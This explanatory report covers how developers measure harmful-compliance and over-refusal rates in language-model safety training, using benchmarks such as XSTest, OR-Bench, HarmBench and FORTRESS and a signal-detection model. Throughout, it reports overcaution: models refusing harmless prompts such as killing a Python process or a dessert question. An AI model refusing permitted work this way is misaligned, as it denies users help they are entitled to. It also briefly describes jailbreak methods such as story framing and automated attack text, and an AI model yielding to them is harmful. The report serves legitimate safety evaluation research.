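# Harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates as a joint target for safety training

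## Two opposite errors in safety training

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not consistently help users or decline their requests. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, using far less data, chosen far more carefully. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with dangerous requests.

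Safety training can fail in two opposite ways. The model may help with something harmful, such as writing a scam email, or it may refuse a harmless request because the wording looks alarming, such as a programmer's question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Training that reduces the first error often increases the second, so developers now measure both.

### Post-training and its recipes

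*Llama 2* (2023) describes a fairly typical training sequence for the chat models Meta released in July 2023. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour, along with safe, helpful answers, and the model learned to imitate those answers. After a few thousand such examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare several answers to one prompt and pick the safest. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer, and the chat model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Meta kept separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two aims conflicted. In another step, context distillation, the researchers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer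 without the instruction.

A post-training recipe is the full set of choices behind such a process: the data, the proportions of the mixture, the method, the reward, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Choices that look minor can matter a great deal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared two kinds of answers in the safety data for Llama-3.1-8B: bare statements of refusal, and reasons for refusing without the refusal itself. After training on 256 bare refusals, the model answered 48% of the safe prompts in one test set, and after training on 1,024 it answered 24%. Its compliance with a standard set of harmful prompts fell only from 3% to 1%. When the same numbers of examples gave reasons instead, the model answered 71% of the safe prompts at both data sizes and complied with 2% to 3% of the harmful ones.

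### Four outcomes and two rates

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted model responses by hand. They counted a refusal as full even if the model offered an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. A partial refusal combines refusing and complying, as when the model protests that killing time at the airport is unsafe but then suggests ways to pass the time. Meta did not count a model's statement that it cannot join a video call as a refusal, because the statement is true. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates refusals in the model's own voice from refusals by the service around it.

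If every request is either harmful or benign, and the model either helps or refuses, there are four outcomes:

| | The model helps | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Harmful compliance (error) | Correct refusal |
| **Benign request** | Correct help | Over-refusal (error) |

Each error has its own rate:

- Harmful-compliance rate = harmful requests on which the model gives harmful help ÷ all harmful requests
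- Over-refusal rate = benign requests that the model refuses ÷ all benign requests

Lower is better for both the harmful-compliance rate and the over-refusal rate. The two rates have separate denominators, so adding benign prompts to a test doesn't change the harmful-compliance rate, and neither rate can be calculated from the other.

The table is simplified, because a model can respond to a harmful request at some length without doing harm, for example by explaining why the request is dangerous. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) therefore labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and counted only unsafe compliance towards the harmful-compliance rate. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests may thus have a harmful-compliance rate below 20%.

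### Why one rate is not enough

It is easy to build a model with a 0% harmful-compliance rate or a 0% over-refusal rate if the other rate is ignored. A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" never complies with a harmful request, which no serious assistant is likely to match, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%. A model that does whatever anyone asks has an over-refusal rate of 0%, but it will also explain to any user how to build a bomb.

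Röttger and colleagues built their test with both extremes in mind. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In 2023 they ran it on three models, two of them with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation). Two of the operating points, meaning the pairs of rates that a model shows on given prompts, came surprisingly close to the imaginary cases:

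| Model, 2023 | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Llama 2 with its original prompt fully complied with none of the unsafe requests, but fully refused 95 of the 250 safe ones. For example, it would not say where to buy a can of coke. Mistral 7B answered almost everything, including most of the unsafe prompts. Adding a guardrail prompt made it much safer but also made it refuse more harmless questions. The unsafe prompts are a small contrast set and, as Röttger and colleagues point out, not a full test of safety, so the zeros in the last column are weak evidence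 that a model is safe.

Ordinary training can also push a model most of the way to the first extreme. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted an assistant that refuses to help with political manipulation but still answers factual questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on refusals of harmful political prompts. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general harmfulness benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The same model, which López-Ávila and colleagues call a "blunt refusal machine", now refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. The harmfulness benchmarks alone would not have shown this increase.

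A developer can't reliably infer one rate from the other. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). On one benchmark of borderline requests, Llama-3-8B refused more benign prompts than DeepSeek-R1-7B (11.12% against 0.26%) and gave unsafe answers to fewer toxic ones (0.30% against 29.71%). But Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. These results compare different models from different developers, so they don't show what happens when one developer changes the training recipe for one model. In that case the two rates often do move in opposite directions, which is how developers came to notice over-refusal.

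### How the second rate entered the field, 2022–2024

The early history begins with Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which collected two separate sets of human comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained only on helpfulness systematically scored the more harmful answer higher, and models trained only on harmlessness did the same for the less helpful answer.

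The same conflict showed up in the chat models. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that a model probably needs to say little more than "I can't answer that" to score well on the hostile prompts, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Their data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had always marked the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but got no examples of a really good reply to a bad request. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but did not yet report an over-refusal rate. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) still finds the conflict in reward models trained on both aims together.

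Meta measured over-refusal for Llama 2 in 2023. Its researchers held the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 samples and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety samples. The average safety score rose steeply with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed level.

However, when the researchers talked to the models, they noticed that the versions with more safety data had become overcautious. The 10% version wrote jokes for a comedy roast when asked, but the 50% version declined, saying that roasts may be hurtful. The 50% version also called a question about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert, inappropriate and offensive. The training signal favoured refusing this harmless question over attempting it. The safety reward model gave the refusal 0.89, but gave only 0.53 to the answer from the version without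 safety data, which recognised that the name referred to a dish but mistook it for a Thai one.

The team then measured how often the model declined legitimate prompts because of irrelevant safety concerns, which it called false refusals. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate was about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, which the researchers had chosen because they look dangerous but are not. On both sets, the rate rose with the share of safety data. The average over ordinary prompts could miss the problem because almost none of those prompts sounded dangerous.

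Users outside Meta encountered the same behaviour, and XSTest measured how often it occurred. An early version of that work was among the criticisms that led Meta to drop Llama 2's original system prompt. As the table above shows, removing it cut full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%, which is still a high rate.

By July 2024, the over-refusal rate had become part of the training target. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta named the violation rate, its term for harmful compliance, and the false refusal rate as the two primary metrics for safety fine-tuning. It built internal test sets for both, with more than 4,000 prompts per capability or language. The harmless prompts included questions such as how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. Meta also added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data, so that the model would see harmless look-alikes as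 well as harmful requests. It trained models on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and plotted both rates for each. For languages other than English, it added adversarial and borderline examples in rounds and monitored both rates throughout.

There was still a trade-off when Meta put its Llama Guard filter on both the inputs and outputs of the largest model. Violations in English fell by 86%, but false refusals roughly doubled. Outsiders can't check the comparisons with other companies' models because the test prompts are private, which is also why Meta left the competitors anonymous.

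Studies differ on whether over-refusal has declined since Llama 2. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tests prompts that assign the model a sociodemographic persona, finds a substantial drop from earlier to later Llama models. It also finds a rise in Google's Gemma family, where one Gemma 2 model falsely refused 13.18% of prompts in an offensiveness task. Al Hasan and Biswas used text about demographic groups and found that the Llama rate rose slightly, from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both findings can be true because the prompts differ, so a claim that a model refuses less means little unless it specifies the prompts.

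### Climbing a pair

Progress is easier to measure in capabilities research than in safety research. If the goal is to solve more mathematics problems, a single number, the share of problems solved, shows whether a new training recipe helps. Late in 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues observed in *HELM Safety* that the prominent capability evaluations were fairly standardized but safety evaluations largely were not. To address this, they ran 24 models on the same five safety benchmarks and ranked them by their average score. But three of the five benchmarks contain only harmful requests or attacks, so a model that refuses everything would score very well on them. Only XSTest directly tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

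Keeping the two rates separate avoids this problem but creates another. In a hypothetical example, one recipe yields 2% harmful compliance and 10% over-refusal, and another yields 4% and 3%. Neither recipe is better on both rates, so both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, and the rates alone do not determine which one to build on.

A human team can argue about such a case and decide. An automated search over recipes is a program that picks a recipe, trains a model with it, measures the result and uses the measurement to pick the next recipe. Sometimes a language model proposes the changes. The program repeats this loop many times without a person weighing each result, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as an improvement. Capabilities research can use a single agreed score for this. Whether safety training can make the same kind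 of progress with two measures, the harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates, is an open question.

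## How the two rates are measured

Each rate depends on which prompts are used, how the model is run, how responses are labeled and what the denominator is. Any of these choices can move a rate by tens of percentage points, even if the model stays the same.

### One measurement from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants the operating point of a new model and uses XSTest. The first step, choosing prompts, is already done. Röttger and colleagues made each unsafe prompt by changing as few words as possible in a safe one, so the prompt about killing a Python process has an unsafe twin about killing a person. (There are fewer unsafe prompts than safe ones because some of them serve as the twin of two.)

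Next, the developer sends every prompt to the model and stores the responses. The temperature is usually set to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word and a rerun gives nearly the same answers. Temperature matters very little, though. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tried five settings on two models, and the over-refusal rates moved by at most two points. The system prompt matters much more. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the old Llama 2 system prompt, it refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and about 55% more of the benign ones. A published rate therefore applies to the model with the system prompt used in the test.

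The developer then labels each response and calculates both rates. If the model refuses 20 of the 250 safe prompts and gives harmful help on 6 of the 200 unsafe ones, its over-refusal rate is 8% and its harmful-compliance rate is 3%.

Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refuses 4.22% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Each refusal would add 0.4 points, so 4.22% isn't a possible result. Nineteen refusals divided by 450 is 4.22%, which suggests that they divided by the total number of safe and unsafe prompts. If so, the over-refusal rate is 7.6% (19 out of 250). The harmful-compliance rates on XSTest would be off by even more. The 12.44% reported for DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, would be 56 out of 200 unsafe prompts, or 28%.

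### The benign set decides the over-refusal rate

Over-refusal is hard to measure with a random sample of benign user requests, because models refuse very few of them. At Meta's rate of about 0.05%, a test with 10,000 such prompts would produce about five refusals, too few to compare two training recipes.

BOLD, one of the sets that Al Hasan and Biswas used, is somewhat closer to ordinary text than most safety tests. It has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia, on topics such as professions, religions and political ideologies. Llama-2-7B refused 8.87% of them, Llama-3-8B 2.80% and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.03%. But on the benign half of ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3-8B refused more often than Llama-2-7B (17.08% versus 6.62%).

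Most researchers get around the shortage of refusals by writing safe prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest has 25 safe prompts of each of ten types. Some use a figure of speech, such as making someone explode with laughter, or a word with a second, harmless meaning. Others mention violence that is harmless because of its target or because it happens in a video game. The rest ask about definitions, historical events, nonsensical cases of discrimination, and private details of public bodies or fictional characters.

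The mix of prompt types affects the overall refusal rate. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 prompts in 2023, and 13 of those 16 asked for a fictional character's personal data, such as James Bond's social security number. Without that type, its full-refusal rate would have been 1.3% instead of 6.4%. Another type puts a violent phrase in a safe context, and Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of those 25 prompts and partially refused the other. XSTest gives each type the same weight, although Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that users are more likely to ask about killing a Python process than about a fictional character's personal data.

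XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, is also becoming less useful as models improve. Cui and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. A Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, which holds responses from 81 models to all 450 prompts, now lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

**OR-Bench.** Cui and colleagues automated the writing to get more prompts, and harder ones. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each request into five versions meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. For example, a request for help breaking into a house might become a question from someone who has lost their house keys. Three other models then voted on whether each version was safe, and about 80,000 prompts passed.

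In a comparison with human labels, the three-model vote wrongly passed 16% of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. Some models refuse only 1% or 2% of the prompts in this set, so a good part of their apparent over-refusal could be correct refusal.

The team also made a hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, from safe prompts that at least three large models had refused. The same models look completely different on the two sets:

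| Model | Over-refusal, full set (80,000 prompts) | Over-refusal, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 9.7% |

Cui and colleagues used refusal phrases to label the full set and GPT-4 to label the hard subset, but this difference in method explains little of the gap. When they applied both methods to the same samples from six models, the results differed by at most 5.5 points.

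The gap comes mainly from how Cui and colleagues selected the prompts. They defined the hard subset by the refusals of a group of models that included Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, which raises those models' refusal rates on it. Llama 2 70B refuses less than Llama 2 7B on the full set but more on the hard subset, and Cui and colleagues suspect that the selection is the reason. They describe the hard-subset results as amplified and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. But the full set began as 20,000 toxic requests, so it doesn't represent normal use well either.

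### The harmful set matters just as much

*HarmBench* (2024) is a common source of harmful requests. It was created because teams were testing their attacks and defences on different prompts with different measures, and its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes its categories: standard requests, requests embedded in a realistic context, requests for copyrighted text, and requests that involve images. HarmBench also includes a classifier, a model trained to detect harmful responses, which agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does.

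A developer can give the model the HarmBench requests directly, to measure how often it complies when someone asks for something harmful without trying to hide it. The developer can also disguise the requests or pressure the model, in which case the harmful-compliance rate becomes an attack success rate. People write some of these attacks, and might put a request inside a story or give a professional pretext for it. For other attacks, a program searches for text that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the request.

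Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench both ways, with plain requests and with an automated attack. Two judge models scored the responses for harmlessness, where 1 is best:

| Model, 2024 | Plain requests | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 |

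Scores fell by 25.9% on average across the nine models, but by very different amounts. GPT-4 Turbo ranked third on plain requests and sixth under attack, while Llama 3 8B went from sixth to third. A developer who tests only plain requests could therefore pick the wrong model for a setting where people attack it. The test used old models and one old attack, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

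Sets of plain harmful prompts also differ from each other. Cui and colleagues collected about 600 toxic prompts and compared seven models on them and on AdvBench, an earlier set. The models ranked almost identically on the two sets (a rank correlation of 0.991), but Llama-3-70B accepted 3.3% of the AdvBench prompts and 21.3% of the prompts in the new set. Much of this gap probably comes from sexual requests, which their set includes and several models often answer. Llama-3-70B accepted 55.7% of the toxic prompts in that category and 4.3% of those about self-harm. A single harmful-compliance rate averages over these different kinds of harm, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

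### Pairs written by experts

XSTest and OR-Bench mostly cover everyday risks. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests national security and public safety risks, where the same knowledge can help an attacker or a defender. Experienced red teamers (people who probe models for weaknesses) wrote 500 adversarial prompts for the public set: 180 on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 132 on political violence and terrorism, and 188 on crime and fraud. A second expert checked each prompt.

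For every adversarial prompt, the red teamer also wrote a benign one on a similar topic. One pair concerns the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston. In the adversarial prompt, the user wants the heist retold with modern technology, including how the robbers systematically disable today's security systems. In the benign one, the user wants an account of what happened. The benign prompt is also shorter and lacks the elaborate framing, so a model might tell the two apart by style rather than by how dangerous the request is. In XSTest's contrast pairs, the safe and unsafe prompts differ by one or two words.

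Adversarial prompts have the same selection problem as OR-Bench's hard subset. A prompt that red teamers develop against one company's model will probably work best on that company's models. To spread the disadvantage, Knight and colleagues developed about a fifth of their prompts against models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest against other developers' models.

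Each adversarial prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains specific dangerous content. The rubric is meant to avoid counting a response as a successful attack when it sounds cooperative but contains nothing useful, such as instructions that wouldn't work. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard for the test, explains the scoring. Three judge models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority decides. If the majority says yes to two questions out of five, the response scores 40. The average risk score is the mean over all adversarial prompts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of benign prompts that the tested model refused, as judged by a fourth model, GPT-4o-mini.

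| Model | Average risk score (0–100) | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 54.89 | 1.38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

These figures include private prompts, so they differ somewhat from those in the original paper. Scale AI lists risk scores of about 20 for some newer models, such as Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6, but no over-refusal scores, so it is impossible to tell whether the models achieved these risk scores by refusing more.

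The risk score averages how harmful a model's responses are, so it reflects severity better than a harmful-compliance rate does, but it can't show how often the model fails. A model that helps fully with one adversarial request in five and refuses the rest scores 20, and so does a model that gives a fifth of the dangerous details every time. If any harmful detail counts as harmful help, the first model has a harmful-compliance rate of 20% and the second has a rate of 100%.

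Researchers have since extended the design to other languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has 1,235 adversarial tasks with benign counterparts and rubrics. The tasks come in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, so researchers can separate the effect of language from that of setting.

### Labelling the responses

The easiest way to label a response is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This works surprisingly well for a rough comparison, but it mislabels some responses. GPT-4 once answered a question about disposing of a dead hamster by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the phrase search counted this as a refusal. The search can also mislabel a response that starts with a refusal and then does what the user asked.

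Röttger and colleagues compared phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge with their own hand labels. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the same 250 responses to safe prompts give four different over-refusal rates:

- 36% if GPT-4 labels the responses and partial refusals count
- 38% if people label them and only full refusals count
- 48.4% with phrase matching
- 59.6% if people label them and partial refusals count

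The human labels are fairly reliable, since two annotators agreed on at least 93.8% of the responses from every model. Most of the spread comes from partial refusals, which GPT-4 mostly failed to recognise. Whether to count them is a matter of judgment. Counting only full refusals makes sense for measuring how much help users lose, since a user who gets a lecture and then an answer still has the answer, but it leaves out the annoyance of the lecture.

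**Two labels or three.** On harmful prompts, the labels matter even more. With only two labels, refusal and compliance, every response that isn't a refusal counts as a failure, even one that corrects the harmful premise of the question. The three labels of Al Hasan and Biswas (refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance) avoid this. They used OR-Bench's toxic prompts, as did Cui and colleagues, whose judge only separated answers from refusals:

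| Model | Toxic prompts accepted (Cui and colleagues) | Unsafe compliance (Al Hasan and Biswas) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 4.30% |

The judges and test conditions also differed, so the third label may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is what one would expect if models often respond to toxic prompts without doing harm. The three-label scheme is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it requires the judge to decide whether a response is harmful, which is harder than deciding whether it is a refusal.

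Al Hasan and Biswas tested how far judges agree by having two models from different companies, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, label the same responses. The two agreed very closely on over-refusal. Their results had a correlation of 0.990, where 1 is perfect, and their labels had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.847. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, the over-refusal rate was 8.61% with one judge and 8.71% with the other.

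The correlation for harmful compliance fell to 0.356. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11%, and the Qwen judge gave it 1.12%, about ten times as high. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that included a disclaimer, opened with a warning or helped indirectly. The correlation may be low partly because most models had harmful-compliance rates close to zero on ToxiGen, so a handful of disputed responses could change their ranking. This explanation doesn't help developers much, because a well-trained model has a rate close to zero.

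It's less clear which judge is right. One of the researchers read 50 XSTest responses on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and with the Qwen judge on 41. A person can't agree with both judges when their labels differ, so the two counts should total no more than 50. The paper also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to read. The check is poor evidence that the Llama judge is better, but the large gap between the two judges doesn't depend on it.

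In XSTest (2023), the measured compliance rate also depended on who labelled the responses. Human annotators found that Llama 2 without a system prompt fully complied with none of the 200 unsafe prompts. GPT-4 labelled 27% of the same responses as full compliance.

Judges can also refuse to grade a response. Kaiyom and colleagues asked several models to grade the responses of DBRX, a fairly compliant model, to HarmBench. GPT-4o graded all of them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%, mostly because it declined to assess harmful text. Judges are more likely to refuse when a response is more harmful, so a developer who drops the ungraded responses will underestimate the harmful-compliance rate. When GPT-4 refused to classify 11 responses from Mistral 7B, Röttger and colleagues counted all of them as full compliance.

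### From a test set to real users

Even with perfect labels, neither rate shows how many people a model affects, because that also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 10,000 users each send one request, one of those requests is harmful, and the model refuses 1% of benign requests in real traffic. The model then refuses about 100 benign requests. Even if it also refuses the harmful one, about 99% of its refusals are mistakes.

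In general:

benign requests refused per harmful request blocked = (1 − p) × o ÷ (p × b)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, o is the over-refusal rate on real traffic, and b is the share of harmful requests that the model blocks. If the model blocks only 80% of harmful requests, the number of benign users turned away for each harmful request blocked rises from 100 to 125. If the over-refusal rate is 0.05%, as Meta found on ordinary prompts, and the model blocks every harmful request, the number is about 5. The over-refusal rate would have to be about 0.01% to bring it down to one.

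A 1% rate may still be acceptable. Refusing 100 people who wanted a recipe or a joke might be justified if it stops one serious attack, but not if it only stops a rude limerick. Röttger and colleagues point out that over-refusal makes a model less helpful but doesn't obviously cause harm itself, so some of it may be worth tolerating.

The calculation only works with an over-refusal rate from real traffic. It would be a mistake to put in a rate of 10% from a deliberately hard benign set and conclude that the model turns away 10% of its users. Suppose that 0.5% of benign requests resemble the prompts in the hard set, and that the model refuses 10% of those and 0.01% of all other benign requests. The overall rate is then:

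0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%

About 6 benign users in 10,000 get a refusal, not 1,000. The 0.5% is invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real share from its own traffic. A hard set is still useful for comparing two recipes because it produces enough refusals to show a difference. With only a few hundred prompts, though, a gap of two or three points may be noise. The average also doesn't show who gets the refusals. A toxicologist or a security engineer may ask alarming-sounding questions all day and could be refused close to 10% of the time.

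## Strictness, discrimination and the frontier

Suppose a developer changes a training recipe and the over-refusal rate falls from 16% to 7%. The new model may be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or it may refuse fewer requests of both kinds. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know how the over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates depend on each other.

### One threshold, two errors

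Signal detection theory is a standard model in psychology for decisions like this. In the version that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. For a language model, the signal is a harmful request, the report is a refusal, and the evidence is how dangerous the request appears.

Assume that the apparent danger of benign requests follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful requests, the distribution has the same width but its mean is d. The language model refuses every request whose apparent danger is above a threshold t. Then:

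- Over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- Harmful-compliance rate = Φ(t − d)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The model refuses a benign request when the request's danger is above t, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(t). It complies with a harmful request when the request's danger is below t, which happens with probability Φ(t − d) because harmful requests are centred on d.

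The threshold t sets the strictness (a low t means a strict model), and d is the discrimination. Some values:

| Discrimination (d) | Threshold (t) | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

With d = 2, loosening the threshold from 1 to 1.5 cuts over-refusal by 9 points but almost doubles harmful compliance. If training also raises d to 3, over-refusal falls by the same 9 points and harmful compliance also falls. Raising d while leaving the threshold at 1 lowers only harmful compliance, so a developer who wants to lower both rates has to loosen the threshold too.

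The formulas also work backwards. If z is the inverse of Φ, then:

- t = −z(over-refusal rate)
- d = −z(over-refusal rate) − z(harmful-compliance rate)

If both rates are 15.9%, d = 1 + 1 = 2. Researchers often measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two distributions instead, as c = t − d/2. When c is zero, the two rates are equal, and a lower c means a stricter model.

OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024 differ in both strictness and discrimination. Cui and colleagues found that the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. The January 2024 release refused 12.7% but also answered more toxic prompts, which looks like a looser threshold. GPT-4 Turbo refused the same share of benign prompts as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo and far more of the toxic ones, so it discriminated better between the two.

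### Moving the threshold in one model

If strictness and discrimination are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this with 13 models. They wrote eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Some types told the model to refuse unsafe requests, for example, while others told it to answer directly or to ask about unclear requests. They sent the same HarmBench and XSTest requests under every prompt and calculated d and c from the refusals.

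The prompts mostly changed strictness. The average c was 0.553 under the prompts to answer and 0.302 under the prompts to refuse, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. With d fixed at 2.4, close to the averages in the experiment, that shift would raise over-refusal from 4.0% to 6.7% and lower the share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse from about 26% to 18%. More detailed prompts also made the models stricter but hardly changed d (2.36 for vague prompts and 2.41 for the most detailed), which varied much more between models than between prompts.

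Some of this evidence is weak. The ten open models responded to 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30. A human rater agreed with the automatic labels on 68.6% of a sample from those three models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, so their figures overstate harmful compliance.

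The same formula gives d ≈ 1.4 for older tests by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of toxic prompts and 12.7% of the hard benign ones. Adding a safety system prompt raised both figures sharply but left d at about 1.4. The prompt made the model much safer, but lowering the model's refusal threshold would have had roughly the same effect.

Mistral 7B is a counterexample. In the XSTest results of Röttger and colleagues, the guardrail prompt that made it refuse more also raised its d, calculated the same way, from 2.1 to 3.1. A plausible explanation is that the model could already recognise many unsafe requests but had little training to refuse them, and the prompt made it act on what it recognised. Because d is calculated here from the model's behaviour, it may understate how well the model recognises danger.

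Experiments on models' internal activations suggest the same thing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) pushed the activations of several models along a "harmfulness" direction while they processed harmless instructions. This didn't always cause a refusal, whereas pushing along a separate "refusal" direction generally caused more refusals. This is roughly what one would expect if a model first registers danger and then applies some kind of threshold, although the real process is probably less tidy.

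Researchers can also use such edits to vary strictness gradually. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) increased the strength of several refusal-related directions and found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together for every direction. At moderate strength, some directions were more selective than others, but at high strength these differences nearly disappeared because the model was refusing almost everything.

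*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) did the opposite and weakened false refusals. Llama-2-13B was so strict that it answered only 5.5% of a hard set of harmless but alarming prompts. As the edit made the model less strict, it started answering those prompts before harmful ones. A very strict model can therefore become much more useful with little loss of safety. The theory also predicts this. With d = 3, moving t from 0 to 0.5 cuts over-refusal from 50% to 30.9% and raises harmful compliance only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

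### What the theory leaves out

Signal detection theory is a useful simplification, but several of its assumptions are doubtful for language models.

- **Equal widths.** Harmful requests may vary more in apparent danger than benign ones. With d = 3 and t = 1.5, a standard deviation of 1.5 for harmful requests would raise harmful compliance from 6.7% to 15.9%. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal widths as well, and the curves they drew for each model come from the formula, since they didn't vary the threshold step by step.
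- **One scale of danger.** A model can be strict about one topic and relaxed about another. Claude 3 Opus refused 39.2% of the sexual prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and at least 90% of the prompts in each of the other nine categories. No single threshold describes that.
- **Two possible responses.** The theory has no place for safe completion, in which the model helps with the harmless part of a request. A model that learns to do this can lower its harmful-compliance rate without refusing anything more.
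- **Fixed prompts.** The value of d depends on the prompts as well as the model. An attacker who disguises harmful requests makes them look less dangerous, which lowers d. Hard benign prompts have a similar effect from the other side. If their average danger is 1 instead of 0, a model with t = 1.5 refuses 30.9% of them instead of 6.7%.

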